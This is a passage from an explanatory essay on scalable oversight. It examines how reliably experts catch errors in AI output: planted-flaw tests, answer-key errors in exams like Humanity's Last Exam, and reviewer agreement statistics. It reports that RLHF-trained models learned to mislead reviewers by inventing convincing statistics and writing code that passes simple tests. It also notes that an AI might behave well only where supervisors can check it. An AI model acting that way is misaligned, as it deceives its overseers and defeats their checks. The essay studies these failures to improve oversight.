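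This leaves the testers with a trade-off. Leike would like the model that plants the flaws to be as strong as the model that helps reviewers find them, so that the second model can understand what is wrong. He suggests using the same model for both tasks. But a model may easily recognise the sort of flaw it would have planted.

Testers can measure the effect of the traces that editing leaves by editing some sound replies too. Suppose reviewers flag 60% of the replies with a planted flaw, 10% of the untouched replies, and 50% of the sound replies that testers harmlessly reworded. Most of the reviewers' apparent success then comes from noticing the rewording.

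This control can't show whether planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones. Asked whether the flaws in the misleading summaries were less subtle than those in the model-written ones, Leike said that people would introduce flaws that weren't hard to find. If he is right, a bad result is still informative, because reviewers who find only 27% of the easy flaws will presumably find an even smaller share of the hard ones. A good result is much less informative, since reviewers who find every easy flaw may still miss the hard ones.

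There is a particular reason to expect a gap with AI. People can plant only the flaws they think of, while training on human approval leaves behind errors they don't think of. Testers can reduce the gap by collecting mistakes that AI systems have made, as Recchia and colleagues did for some of their datasets. But somebody had to recognise those mistakes first, so they can't include any that every expert overlooked.

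Leike offers his trial as a concrete way to see whether methods of supervision are improving. He doesn't claim it will always be the right measure, and he asks for better ideas. He considers sandwiching "less general" because it is limited to tasks on which testers have experts they can trust. Planted flaws avoid that limit, but people dispute whether they resemble real flaws.

### Weber's detectors and the artificial pulse

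Physicists had the same dispute over Joseph Weber's gravitational-wave detectors. Nobody could send a gravitational wave through the laboratory to test a detector, but they could apply a small electrical force to the aluminium bar and check whether the equipment registered it. As with a planted flaw, the experimenters knew this artificial pulse was there.

Calibration of this kind is a standard reason to trust an instrument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of a new spectrometer, which measures the wavelengths of light a substance gives off. Physicists can test it on hydrogen, whose wavelengths they already know. If the spectrometer reproduces those wavelengths, they have more reason to believe its readings for other substances, and if it doesn't, they have good reason to question those readings. The same entry warns that no such strategy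 guarantees a correct result.

Collins argues that calibration need not have settled the dispute about Weber's bars, because people could disagree about whether an electrical pulse resembles a gravitational wave. Weber accepted the value of these tests, but Collins thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer if he had not.

Some physicists came closer to a real signal by placing moving masses near a bar, in one case rotating dumb-bells, so that the changing gravitational pull would disturb it. According to Collins, Weber could have rejected this test as well by arguing that the pull of a nearby object isn't a gravitational wave. Someone can always point to a remaining difference, however similar the substitute is.

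*Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) describes a disagreement between Collins and Franklin over calibration. Collins thinks calibration can't validate a result on its own, and that physicists escape the circle only through an agreement that comes from outside the experiment. Franklin disagrees and considers calibration a reasonable way to validate results independently of how anybody interprets them. Collins replies that he never called Weber's critics irrational. According to an account in Nautilus, the critics' results were far more credible than Weber's, and by 1975 physicists had agreed that his claim was unsubstantiated.

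Collins is right that a determined opponent can always reject the substitute, but it may still be good evidence if there is reason to think that its remaining difference from the real case doesn't matter. Physicists had such a reason, because they expected a gravitational wave to make the bar vibrate, just as the pulse did. A detector that missed the vibration in one case would probably miss it in the other.

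People who test AI outputs have no comparable theory of what makes an error invisible to experts. It is reasonable to object that natural flaws differ from planted ones, because that difference could be why experts miss the natural ones.

Physicists also check a result by seeing whether different kinds of instrument agree, and a similar strategy would help here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how biologists saw the same dots in cells through several kinds of microscope. It would have been an extraordinary coincidence if instruments that work in different ways had all produced the same false image. Testers could likewise give reviewers flaws that people invent, flaws that models insert, and flaws that AI systems made by themselves and that people discovered only later. If reviewers catch about the same share of each, the testers have some reason to expect a similar share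 for a new kind of flaw. If the catch rates vary widely, say from 20% to 90%, the testers at least know not to rely on any one of them.

### Research that its authors haven't published

If testers can find a reviewer who knows far more than usual about one question, they don't have to plant anything. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found such reviewers among researchers who had written a paper but not yet made it public. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave the paper's central question to an AI agent and asked the researchers to grade its answer as they would a submission to a leading conference.

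The arrangement has two advantages. The agent can't look up the findings, because they aren't on the internet or in its training data. And the graders have worked on the same question for months, while an ordinary referee may have only a few hours and no special knowledge of it.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers. One is about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other is about how to detect changes in the character of the data given to a certain kind of AI model. Such changes can make the model's predictions unreliable. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments.

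The original authors rejected both resulting papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the one on personas a 2 and the one on changing data a 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they abandoned those ideas too early, after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a change from a model's internal workings, found that they failed, and concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

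Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the experiment on changing data with GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the first model or the software around it had caused the problems. They saw many of the same failures, although the new agent used more realistic data and spent its whole budget in just over two days.

These results are good evidence that the agents couldn't yet answer research questions of this kind. They are weaker evidence about errors that experts miss, because the papers were plainly bad. The agents had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, and one of them never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The months the authors had spent on the question would help most in judging a paper that was wrong but would have convinced an ordinary referee, and neither agent produced one.

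A test on two bad papers doesn't show that AI reviewers can take the authors' place. As Kirgis and colleagues note, a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. To measure the false-alarm rate, they would have to give the AI reviewers some good papers too.

The human authors aren't a perfect standard either. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They could give a low grade to a correct but unfamiliar answer, or a high grade to one that repeated their own mistake. Nobody would notice the mistake, since the authors are the most knowledgeable reviewers available. Kirgis and colleagues list the lack of an objective ground truth among the method's weaknesses.

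Shadow evaluations are also slow, because experts need days to review each paper, so there were only two. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace, which could have influenced how they designed and interpreted the experiment. They published the authors' reviews so that readers can judge for themselves.

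### Laypeople and string theory

The reviewers in these tests understood the material at least in outline. Carlsmith considers a much larger gap between the reviewers and the material. He finds it hard to see how AI assistance could enable average workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to evaluate new research in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics.

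This is an intuition, but testers could check it by sandwiching. They could give laypeople a mix of sound and flawed string theory papers, along with the best AI help available, and ask string theorists to grade their verdicts. If the laypeople did no better than chance, that would show that AI help can't close every gap in knowledge. Experts would then have reason to worry about AI research that was as far beyond them as string theory is beyond most people.

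The comparison isn't exact. Unlike laypeople, string theorists have years of practice in finding mistakes in difficult arguments, so they might cope better with the same gap. Nobody has a good way to measure the gap, either. But the example shows why Bowman and colleagues' results need caution. Their participants got 57% of the exam questions right by themselves, and only had to choose among four answers.

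Leike is more hopeful because he thinks evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. If an AI assistant identifies a line of code and an input that will make it fail, a programmer can confirm the bug much more easily than find it alone. He expects the same to hold for academic research, including alignment research. Otherwise, he argues, researchers would be unable to convince one another of good ideas, and everyone would have to arrive at them independently.

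This argument shows that string theorists can judge one another's work more easily than they can produce it, but not that people with much less knowledge can judge it. People can also judge some of Leike's everyday examples, such as sports and smartphones, by results. Anyone can see who won a match, but a new paper in string theory may have no result that a layperson could observe.

One member of his audience said that he often talks to physicists about quantum gravity without really understanding them, and has learnt to get two of them to argue. That may work for someone who knows enough to follow the argument, but Wentworth's medieval lord also had two advisers who disagreed, and he couldn't tell which was right about the gunpowder.

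Leike suggests closing a large gap in stages. People first train an AI assistant on tasks they can judge reliably alone. With its help, they judge somewhat harder tasks and use those to train a better assistant. That assistant then helps them judge harder tasks still. A layperson might never be able to evaluate string theory after one such step, but could perhaps do so after ten.

He admits that it is hard to know which tasks people can judge with a given assistant. An AI system might be better than its supervisors at identifying the tasks they can check, and behave well only on those. To find out whether people and their assistant judge a new set of tasks reliably, testers need the right answers to those tasks, so the regress starts again at each stage. Sandwiching can settle this for the early stages, where experts can still supply the answers, but it leaves open whether success there is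 evidence about the later ones. Even in the early stages, the test is only as reliable as the experts' answers, and experts make mistakes in their own fields.

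## How often experts are right, and what their disagreement shows

Several groups have measured how reliable experts are when nobody is trying to mislead them. Much of the evidence comes from people who wrote very hard exams for AI systems and later found that some of their own answers were wrong.

### Experts who answer each other's questions

GPQA (2023) is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% right, though they spent over half an hour per question on average and could use any website. Guessing among the four options would get 25%. Experts who had a doctorate in the relevant field or were studying for one got 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they recognised in retrospect.

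Even with that correction, specialists disagreed with the answer key on about a quarter of the questions in their own field. The score alone doesn't show whether the specialist or the question's author was wrong.

GPQA has a subset called Diamond, made up of 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Its answers are more likely to be right, because three experts (the question's author and the two validators) arrived at each of them. But if all three held the same mistaken belief, the question would still be included, with a wrong answer.

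### The errors in Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger exam of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and considered only questions that the leading AI models of the time failed to answer correctly. Reviewers with graduate degrees then examined the questions but didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

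The rule that questions must defeat AI models lets in questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers them correctly counts as having failed. In a hypothetical example, people submit 1,000 questions, and 50 have a wrong official answer. The models solve 85% of the 950 sound questions, which leaves about 142. All 50 faulty questions also remain, unless a model happens to make the same mistake as the author. About 26% of the remaining questions are then faulty, although the contributors were right 95% of the time. In this example, 19% of submissions get past the models, which is close to the real figure of about 13,000 questions from over 70,000 logged attempts.

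FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and outside experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos also blames the way the organisers selected questions.

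The organisers ran their own audits, in which question authors could reply to the experts who disagreed with them. Phan and colleagues report a lower disagreement rate of about 18% for chemistry, biology and health. They say it would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to count against a question. They argue that one reviewer often doesn't know enough. In several cases, somebody on the panel knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed and that confirmed the official answer. Some answers also came from a contributor's own laboratory work, which a literature search wouldn't find. This defence is reasonable, but the question authors also had a stake in the result, since an accepted question could earn them a prize and made them eligible to be co-authors.

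In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed the whole exam. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

| Audit | What counted against a question | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers, 300 questions from all subjects | Experts disagreed with the answer after its author could reply | 15.4% |
| Organisers, biology, chemistry and health | The same | about 18% |
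| Organisers, biology, chemistry and health | One expert disagreed | 25% |
| FutureHouse, 321 questions in chemistry and biology | Published research contradicted the answer | about 30% |
| Alibaba, all 2,500 questions | Reviewers couldn't establish whether the question was valid | 28% |
| Alibaba, all 2,500 questions | Reviewers found a flaw they could repair | 46% |

Much of the spread comes from what each team counted. Zhai and colleagues counted 19 kinds of defect, including faulty notation and needless steps in an explanation, so their 46% isn't the share of wrong answers. But even the lowest figure is high for an answer key, and it comes from the exam's own makers, who had already removed or revised questions with problems they found in an earlier audit.

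Eight AI models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong. The models seem to have often been right when the official answer was wrong. But Zhai and colleagues used AI models to flag suspicious questions and suggest repairs. Although experts made the final decisions, some of the improvement may have come from changing the answers to match what AI models tend to say.

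### One problem in twenty, then two in five

Experts also make mistakes in mathematics, where a problem usually has a definite answer. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original problems written by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, had mathematicians review every problem and then gave a random sample to second reviewers, who found errors in about 1 in 20 of them.

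In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. People then checked the problems thoroughly, and a corrected version followed in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the total.

If the second reviewers were looking for the same kinds of error in similar problems, they caught about 5 of every 42 errors, or roughly 12%. This estimate is rough because the two reviews may have counted errors differently and the set may have changed in between. But the second expert opinion was clearly far too reassuring. As with the faulty software tests in SWE-bench Verified, experts had screened the material before anyone used it.

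The higher count came from a check that used an AI system, which can probably work through every problem at a length few referees have time for. This supports Leike's view that AI assistance can make evaluation easier. The remaining 338 problems may still contain errors, since mathematicians and AI systems may miss some of the same ones.

### Two reviewers of the same paper

Exam questions are meant to have one right answer, but reviewing research requires less definite judgements, and scientists agree less often when they do it. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, gave about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021, according to results cited in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026).

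How bad this is depends on the committees' acceptance rate. Suppose each accepts a quarter of the papers. If they chose at random, each would reject about 75% of the other's choices, so 50% is better than chance but still poor. Committees with that 50% rate would still make the same decision on 75% of all papers, mainly because both would reject most of them. Neither figure measures accuracy, because there may be no fact about which papers deserve a limited number of places.

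Kim and colleagues studied individual criticisms instead of decisions. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with their published reviews, and had three AI agents review the same manuscripts. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, significant, and supported by enough evidence from the reviewer.

On average, the scientists accepted as correct 92% of the criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer, 79% of those by the worst, and between 82% and 86% of those by the AI agents. The same scientists chose the best and worst reviewers, which may exaggerate the gap between them. The AI agents' correct criticisms tended to be more significant. When Kim and colleagues counted only criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported, the agent based on GPT-5.2 scored 60% and the best human reviewers scored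 48%.

These scores are themselves expert verdicts, so Kim and colleagues had a second scientist judge 908 of the criticisms independently. The two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, but they would often have agreed by chance, because scientists accepted most criticisms. Two people who each accept 89% of criticisms at random agree about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28.

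If both scientists rejected criticisms equally often, the agreement rate and kappa imply that each rejected about 11% of them and that both rejected about 4%. So when one scientist said that a criticism was wrong, the other agreed only about a third of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer a different measure, Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided verdicts and comes out at 0.82. AC1 fairly summarises agreement over all the criticisms, most of which both scientists accepted, but the one-third figure is more relevant to whether experts can recognise a mistake.

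The journals' reviewers also noticed different things. Only about 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms matched a criticism in another's review of the same paper. If reviewers worked independently and every point was equally easy to notice, this overlap would mean that each reviewer raised about a quarter of all the points that could be raised, and that three reviewers together would raise about 59%. The true shares are probably lower, because points that are obvious to everyone increase the overlap.

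### Slips, missing knowledge and unsettled questions

Experts can disagree because one of them has made a mistake, because they know different things, or because the question has no settled answer. Kim and colleagues give examples of all three.

An AI agent criticised a paper on air pollution for not correcting a known bias in climate models. The paper did correct it, in a passage with its own equation and seven lines of explanation. Anyone who reread the passage could see that the criticism was a slip.

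Another agent criticized a particle physics paper for omitting details that outsiders would need to reproduce the result. A specialist, who had knowledge the agent lacked, explained that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps such details internally and that nobody in the field expects authors to publish them.

The specialist's knowledge of the custom doesn't settle whether CERN *should* publish the details. Expert knowledge often doesn't settle how important something is, either. When the two scientists rated the significance of a criticism on a three-level scale, they agreed only 60% of the time.

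Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, use the term "reasonable pluralism" for deep disagreement among sensible experts. They work with Forum AI, which uses expert judgement to build automated tests of AI systems. If experts disagree because the instructions are vague, the researchers rewrite the instructions. If the disagreement is reasonable pluralism, the researchers ask a larger group and take a majority vote if that group can't agree either.

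Adding reviewers helps with some of these causes much more than with others. The table compares slips, where each reviewer makes a random mistake 10% of the time, with missing knowledge, where one expert in five knows of an old paper that settles the question and everyone else gives the wrong verdict.

| Number of reviewers | Slips: majority is wrong | Missing knowledge: majority is right | Missing knowledge: at least one reviewer knows the paper |
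|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10% | 49% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1% | 91% |

A majority vote almost eliminates random slips. If the problem is missing knowledge, a larger panel makes the vote worse, because the few who know the relevant paper are more likely to be outvoted. But a larger panel is also more likely to include someone who knows it, so reviewers need to exchange reasons before they vote. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam allowed this by letting reviewers and authors respond to each other. Discounting a lone dissenter lowered the exam's disagreement rate from 25% to 18%, which is an improvement only if the dissenters were usually wrong.

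For an unsettled question, adding reviewers only measures more precisely how opinion is divided. If a hundred experts split 55 to 45, a majority vote produces a gold label, but another hundred might easily produce the opposite one. Recording the split would be more honest. For each of their 689 uncertain questions, Zhai and colleagues similarly record why it is uncertain and what kind of specialist might resolve it.

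Ignorance that every expert shares also goes undetected when experts are compared, because it causes no disagreement. Goldfarb and colleagues cite a 2009 paper in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the subject has regularities that people can learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. People who review AI outputs often lack that feedback. A reviewer who approves a flawed output hears about it only if somebody else later discovers the flaw, so a whole profession could keep making the same mistake.

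### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Testers who know how often a reviewer errs can correct for the errors. Kim and colleagues used a language model to decide which of 65,704 pairs of criticisms made the same point. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, the model recognised 87.1% of the matches and wrongly reported a match in 3.2% of the other pairs. Suppose it reports a match in 6% of all pairs. Solving the flag-rate formula for the true share of matches gives (6 − 3.2) ÷ (87.1 − 3.2), or about 3.3%.

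This correction needs some labelled examples. Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate error rates without them when several people judge the same cases. They were interested in medical records, where clinicians may record different answers about a patient and nobody knows which is true.

We can see the idea in a simple case with three reviewers, who each judge whether outputs are sound or flawed. Assume that their errors are independent, that each reviewer does better than chance, and that each is equally accurate on sound and flawed outputs. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, then:

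agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

It is convenient to replace each accuracy with e = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a reviewer who tosses a coin and 1 for a perfect one. The equation becomes:

2 × agreement − 1 = e₁ × e₂

Suppose reviewers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the outputs, reviewers 1 and 3 on 66%, and reviewers 2 and 3 on 62%. The three products are then:

e₁e₂ = 0.48, e₁e₃ = 0.32, e₂e₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives e₁² = 0.64, so e₁ is 0.8 and reviewer 1 is right 90% of the time. Then e₂ is 0.6 and e₃ is 0.4, so reviewers 2 and 3 are right 80% and 70% of the time. The testers have worked this out without knowing the correct verdict on any output.

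The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Reviewers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree as often as reviewers with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, because reversing every verdict doesn't change how often they agree. The testers have to know from some other source that the reviewers are better than chance.

The formula also makes the strong assumption that reviewers are equally accurate on sound and flawed outputs. Three reviewers who approve everything always agree, so the formula gives each an accuracy of 100%, even though none of them would ever catch a flaw. Dawid and Skene's full method allows for different error rates on different kinds of case, but it can't estimate how often reviewers catch flaws if they never flag anything.

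Small samples can also produce impossible estimates. With 100 outputs, the observed agreement between reviewers 2 and 3 could easily be 57% instead of 62%. If the other two agreement rates stayed the same, the formula would put reviewer 1's accuracy at 102%.

### When all the reviewers are wrong together

Collecting more verdicts reduces sampling error but doesn't correct for mistakes that reviewers share. Suppose the same three reviewers are all wrong on 10% of the outputs and behave as before on the rest. They always agree on that 10%, so their pairwise agreement rates rise to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%. This raises the formula's estimates of their skill, even though the extra agreement comes from shared mistakes.

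If they are instead all right together on those outputs, perhaps because the outputs are easy to judge, their agreements rise by the same amount.

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy according to the formula | 90% | 83% | 74% |
| True accuracy if all three are wrong on 10% of outputs | 81% | 72% | 63% |
| True accuracy if all three are right on 10% of outputs | 91% | 82% | 73% |

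The estimates are nearly correct when the reviewers share an insight and 9 to 11 points too high when they share an error. No formula can distinguish the two cases from the verdicts alone, because the verdicts can be identical in both, with only the ground truth about the unanimous outputs differing.

The testers need information from outside the panel, such as outputs whose correct verdicts they already know, or the judgments of a reviewer who doesn't share the panel's blind spots. An AI system might be that reviewer. In Kim and colleagues' study, 26% of the AI agents' criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made, and scientists judged 82% of these correct.

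But several AI systems may not be much better than one. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers and found that two AI agents made the same point in about 21% of pairs, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Part of the difference arises because the AI reviews were shorter, and shorter lists leave fewer pairs that don't match. Even so, agreement among three similar AI systems could appear more independent than it is.

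Kim and colleagues also tested whether AI systems could replace the scientists who judged the criticisms. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with a scientist about whether a criticism was correct 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than two scientists agreed with each other. This makes it a cheap substitute for a scientist, but it may have learnt the scientists' mistakes along with their knowledge.

### Experts who only rule answers out

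Some questions need more knowledge than any one expert has. A patient's symptoms might point to a disease of the heart, the nerves or the immune system, and there may be no specialist who knows enough about all three to make the diagnosis. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, proposes asking each specialist to rule out answers in their own field. A cardiologist who can't identify the disease may still be able to say that it isn't a heart condition.

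Testers can estimate an AI system's accuracy from such answers alone. Suppose each question has K possible answers, one of them correct, and for each question an expert rules out one wrong answer, drawn evenly from all the wrong ones. If the system is right, it never picks the ruled-out answer. If it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong answers, and the chance that the expert ruled out that one is 1 in K − 1. Therefore:

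accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × the rate at which the system picks the ruled-out answer

With four possible answers, a system that picks the ruled-out one on 10% of questions has an accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%.

The testers need more labels than if they knew the correct answers, because most of the system's wrong answers aren't the ones that were ruled out. If the system is 70% accurate, an equally precise estimate takes about 4 times as many labels when there are four possible answers, and about 12 times as many when there are ten. This may still be worthwhile if narrow experts are much easier to find than people who know the correct answer. The proposal also describes ways to combine many ruled-out answers with a few fully labelled questions.

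The expert must not simply rule out the most obviously wrong answer, because an AI system would rarely pick it, and the system's accuracy would look too high. Testers can avoid this by choosing one of the possible answers at random and asking a specialist in that area whether it is correct. If the specialist says no, the testers have ruled out one wrong answer, and each wrong answer was equally likely to be the one chosen. If the specialist says yes, they have the correct answer.

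A more demanding assumption is that the expert never rules out the correct answer. Suppose the system's true accuracy is 70%, but experts rule out the correct answer on 5% of questions. The system will then pick the ruled-out answer on about 13% of questions, and the testers will estimate its accuracy at 61%. This error at least makes the system look worse than it is.

Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose that on 10% of the questions the system picks a wrong answer that seems correct to every expert, so none of them would rule it out. The system then picks the ruled-out answer on about 6.7% of the questions instead of 10%, and the testers estimate its accuracy at 80% when it is still 70%.

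The method also needs a list of possible answers that includes the correct one. A doctor can often supply such a list, but the only possible verdicts on whether a piece of research supports its conclusion are "yes" and "no". Ruling one out is the same as choosing the other, so the expert has to know the answer. And if developers train a system on experts' approval, it may learn to give the wrong answers that experts are least willing to rule out.

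## Whether persuasive wrong answers get past experts

Experts miss errors even when nobody is trying to convince them. They may miss more when the errors come from an AI system that developers have trained on human approval. A study that could show how often such errors get past experts would meet four conditions:

- The reviewers are experts in the subject.
- They have as much time, and as many tools, as they would in real work.
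- The errors come from a system trained to win approval, and not from a researcher who made them up.
- The researchers know the right answers from some source other than the reviewers.

These conditions are hard to combine. If the reviewers are leading specialists with unlimited time, usually nobody knows the answer better than they do. To get a reliable answer key, researchers tend to choose easier questions, reviewers with less expertise, or short time limits.

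### Reviewers before and after a model's training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied errors that came from training on approval, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody told the models to deceive. They took two language models, both small even for 2024, and compared each model's outputs before and after the training.

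One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. It earned rewards from a program that predicts what people will approve. The other model wrote computer programs. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to build such a predictor, so they rewarded the model for any program that passed the two simplest tests for its task. They had noticed that their reviewers also relied mostly on a few simple tests.

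The reviewers weren't experts in any strong sense. Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance website Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question, though the passages would take roughly 15 minutes to read. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students reviewed the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it and write their own tests.

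| Share of wrong outputs that reviewers approved | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, rewards based on verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, rewards based on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training hardly changed how often the models were right, but reviewers approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In one of the passage experiments, reviewers misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's outputs, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

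The table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the number of errors stayed the same. Reviewers noticed 26% to 44% fewer of them after training, as Bowkis and colleagues' argument predicts.

The trained model invented more convincing statistics and picked quotations that seemed to support its answer. Before the training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so the students had to rely more on their own tests. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests, whereas the earlier version's typically failed the first. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't being lazy.

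Wen and colleagues also trained models on correct answers instead of approval. Those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The flawed reward, rather than training itself, therefore seems to be responsible.

The result for programs is partly built into the design, because a model rewarded for passing simple tests will naturally fool people who write simple tests. Wen and colleagues defend the reward by showing that it correlated with a reviewer's verdict almost as well as another reviewer's verdict did (0.59 versus 0.63). The passage experiments don't have this problem. Together, the experiments are good evidence that training on approval can make errors harder to see, at least for non-specialists in a hurry.

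### Doctors and radiologists given wrong advice

Researchers have repeatedly given doctors bad AI advice on purpose. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial in Pakistan. All the participants had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and critically evaluating its output.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment in which 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

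The doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8 to 20). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered-advice group and 76.1% in the other. If those figures cover all six patients, and both groups did equally well on the three with unaltered advice, then the misinformed doctors were right about only 62% of the other three. This may understate the effect of reading bad advice, because NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

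However, the trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap between the groups given good and bad advice may exist because good advice helped, not because bad advice did harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study in which bad advice did do harm. The 223 health professionals in it were significantly less accurate than at baseline when the AI advice was wrong.

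*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They believed that an AI product had suggested a rating for each, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

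| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. But the experiment tested deference to a machine that seemed reliable, not the effect of persuasive arguments. The review mentions the worry that fluent language makes people defer even more, but found no study that tested this directly.

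An expert may also notice an error and act on it anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports on trainee radiologists who saw misleading estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they categorised the image correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the wrong estimate. Someone who measured their catch rate by the categories alone would have counted those cases as successes.

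In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the errors. The experiments show that experts often follow bad advice from a machine, but not whether training a machine on approval makes its bad advice harder to resist.

### Altered scores for teaching videos

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured both a catch rate and a false-alarm rate. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives reasons for its scores. Twelve people first scored 12 videos on their own, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some of its scores had been deliberately changed by two points or more.

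The raters flagged 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 29% of the two-point changes and only 55% of the four-point changes, even though a four-point change turns the lowest possible score into the highest or vice versa. Neutral ratings counted as misses, so some raters who missed a change may have had doubts.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scores are wrong. At these rates, reviewers would flag 44 of the wrong scores and 90 of the 900 sound ones, so two in three flags would be false alarms. Of the 866 scores they let pass, 56 would be wrong, so the review would reduce the share of wrong scores from 10% to 6.5%.

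Dong and colleagues call the raters experts, but they needed only a university degree and some teaching experience. The altered scores were also relatively easy to check. Dong and colleagues dropped 8 of the 34 they had planted, because the raters didn't clearly agree on the right score or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. A single researcher decided the correct scores after reading the AI's comments, which could have biased those scores. But the raters' ability to tell altered scores from sound ones hardly changed when Dong and colleagues instead derived the correct scores from the raters' own first verdicts.

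Raters rarely adopted the altered scores. After seeing one, they revised their own score 21% of the time, and only 17% of those revisions moved towards the altered score. Committing to a score before seeing the AI's may have helped, but the study can't confirm this because nobody saw the AI's score first.

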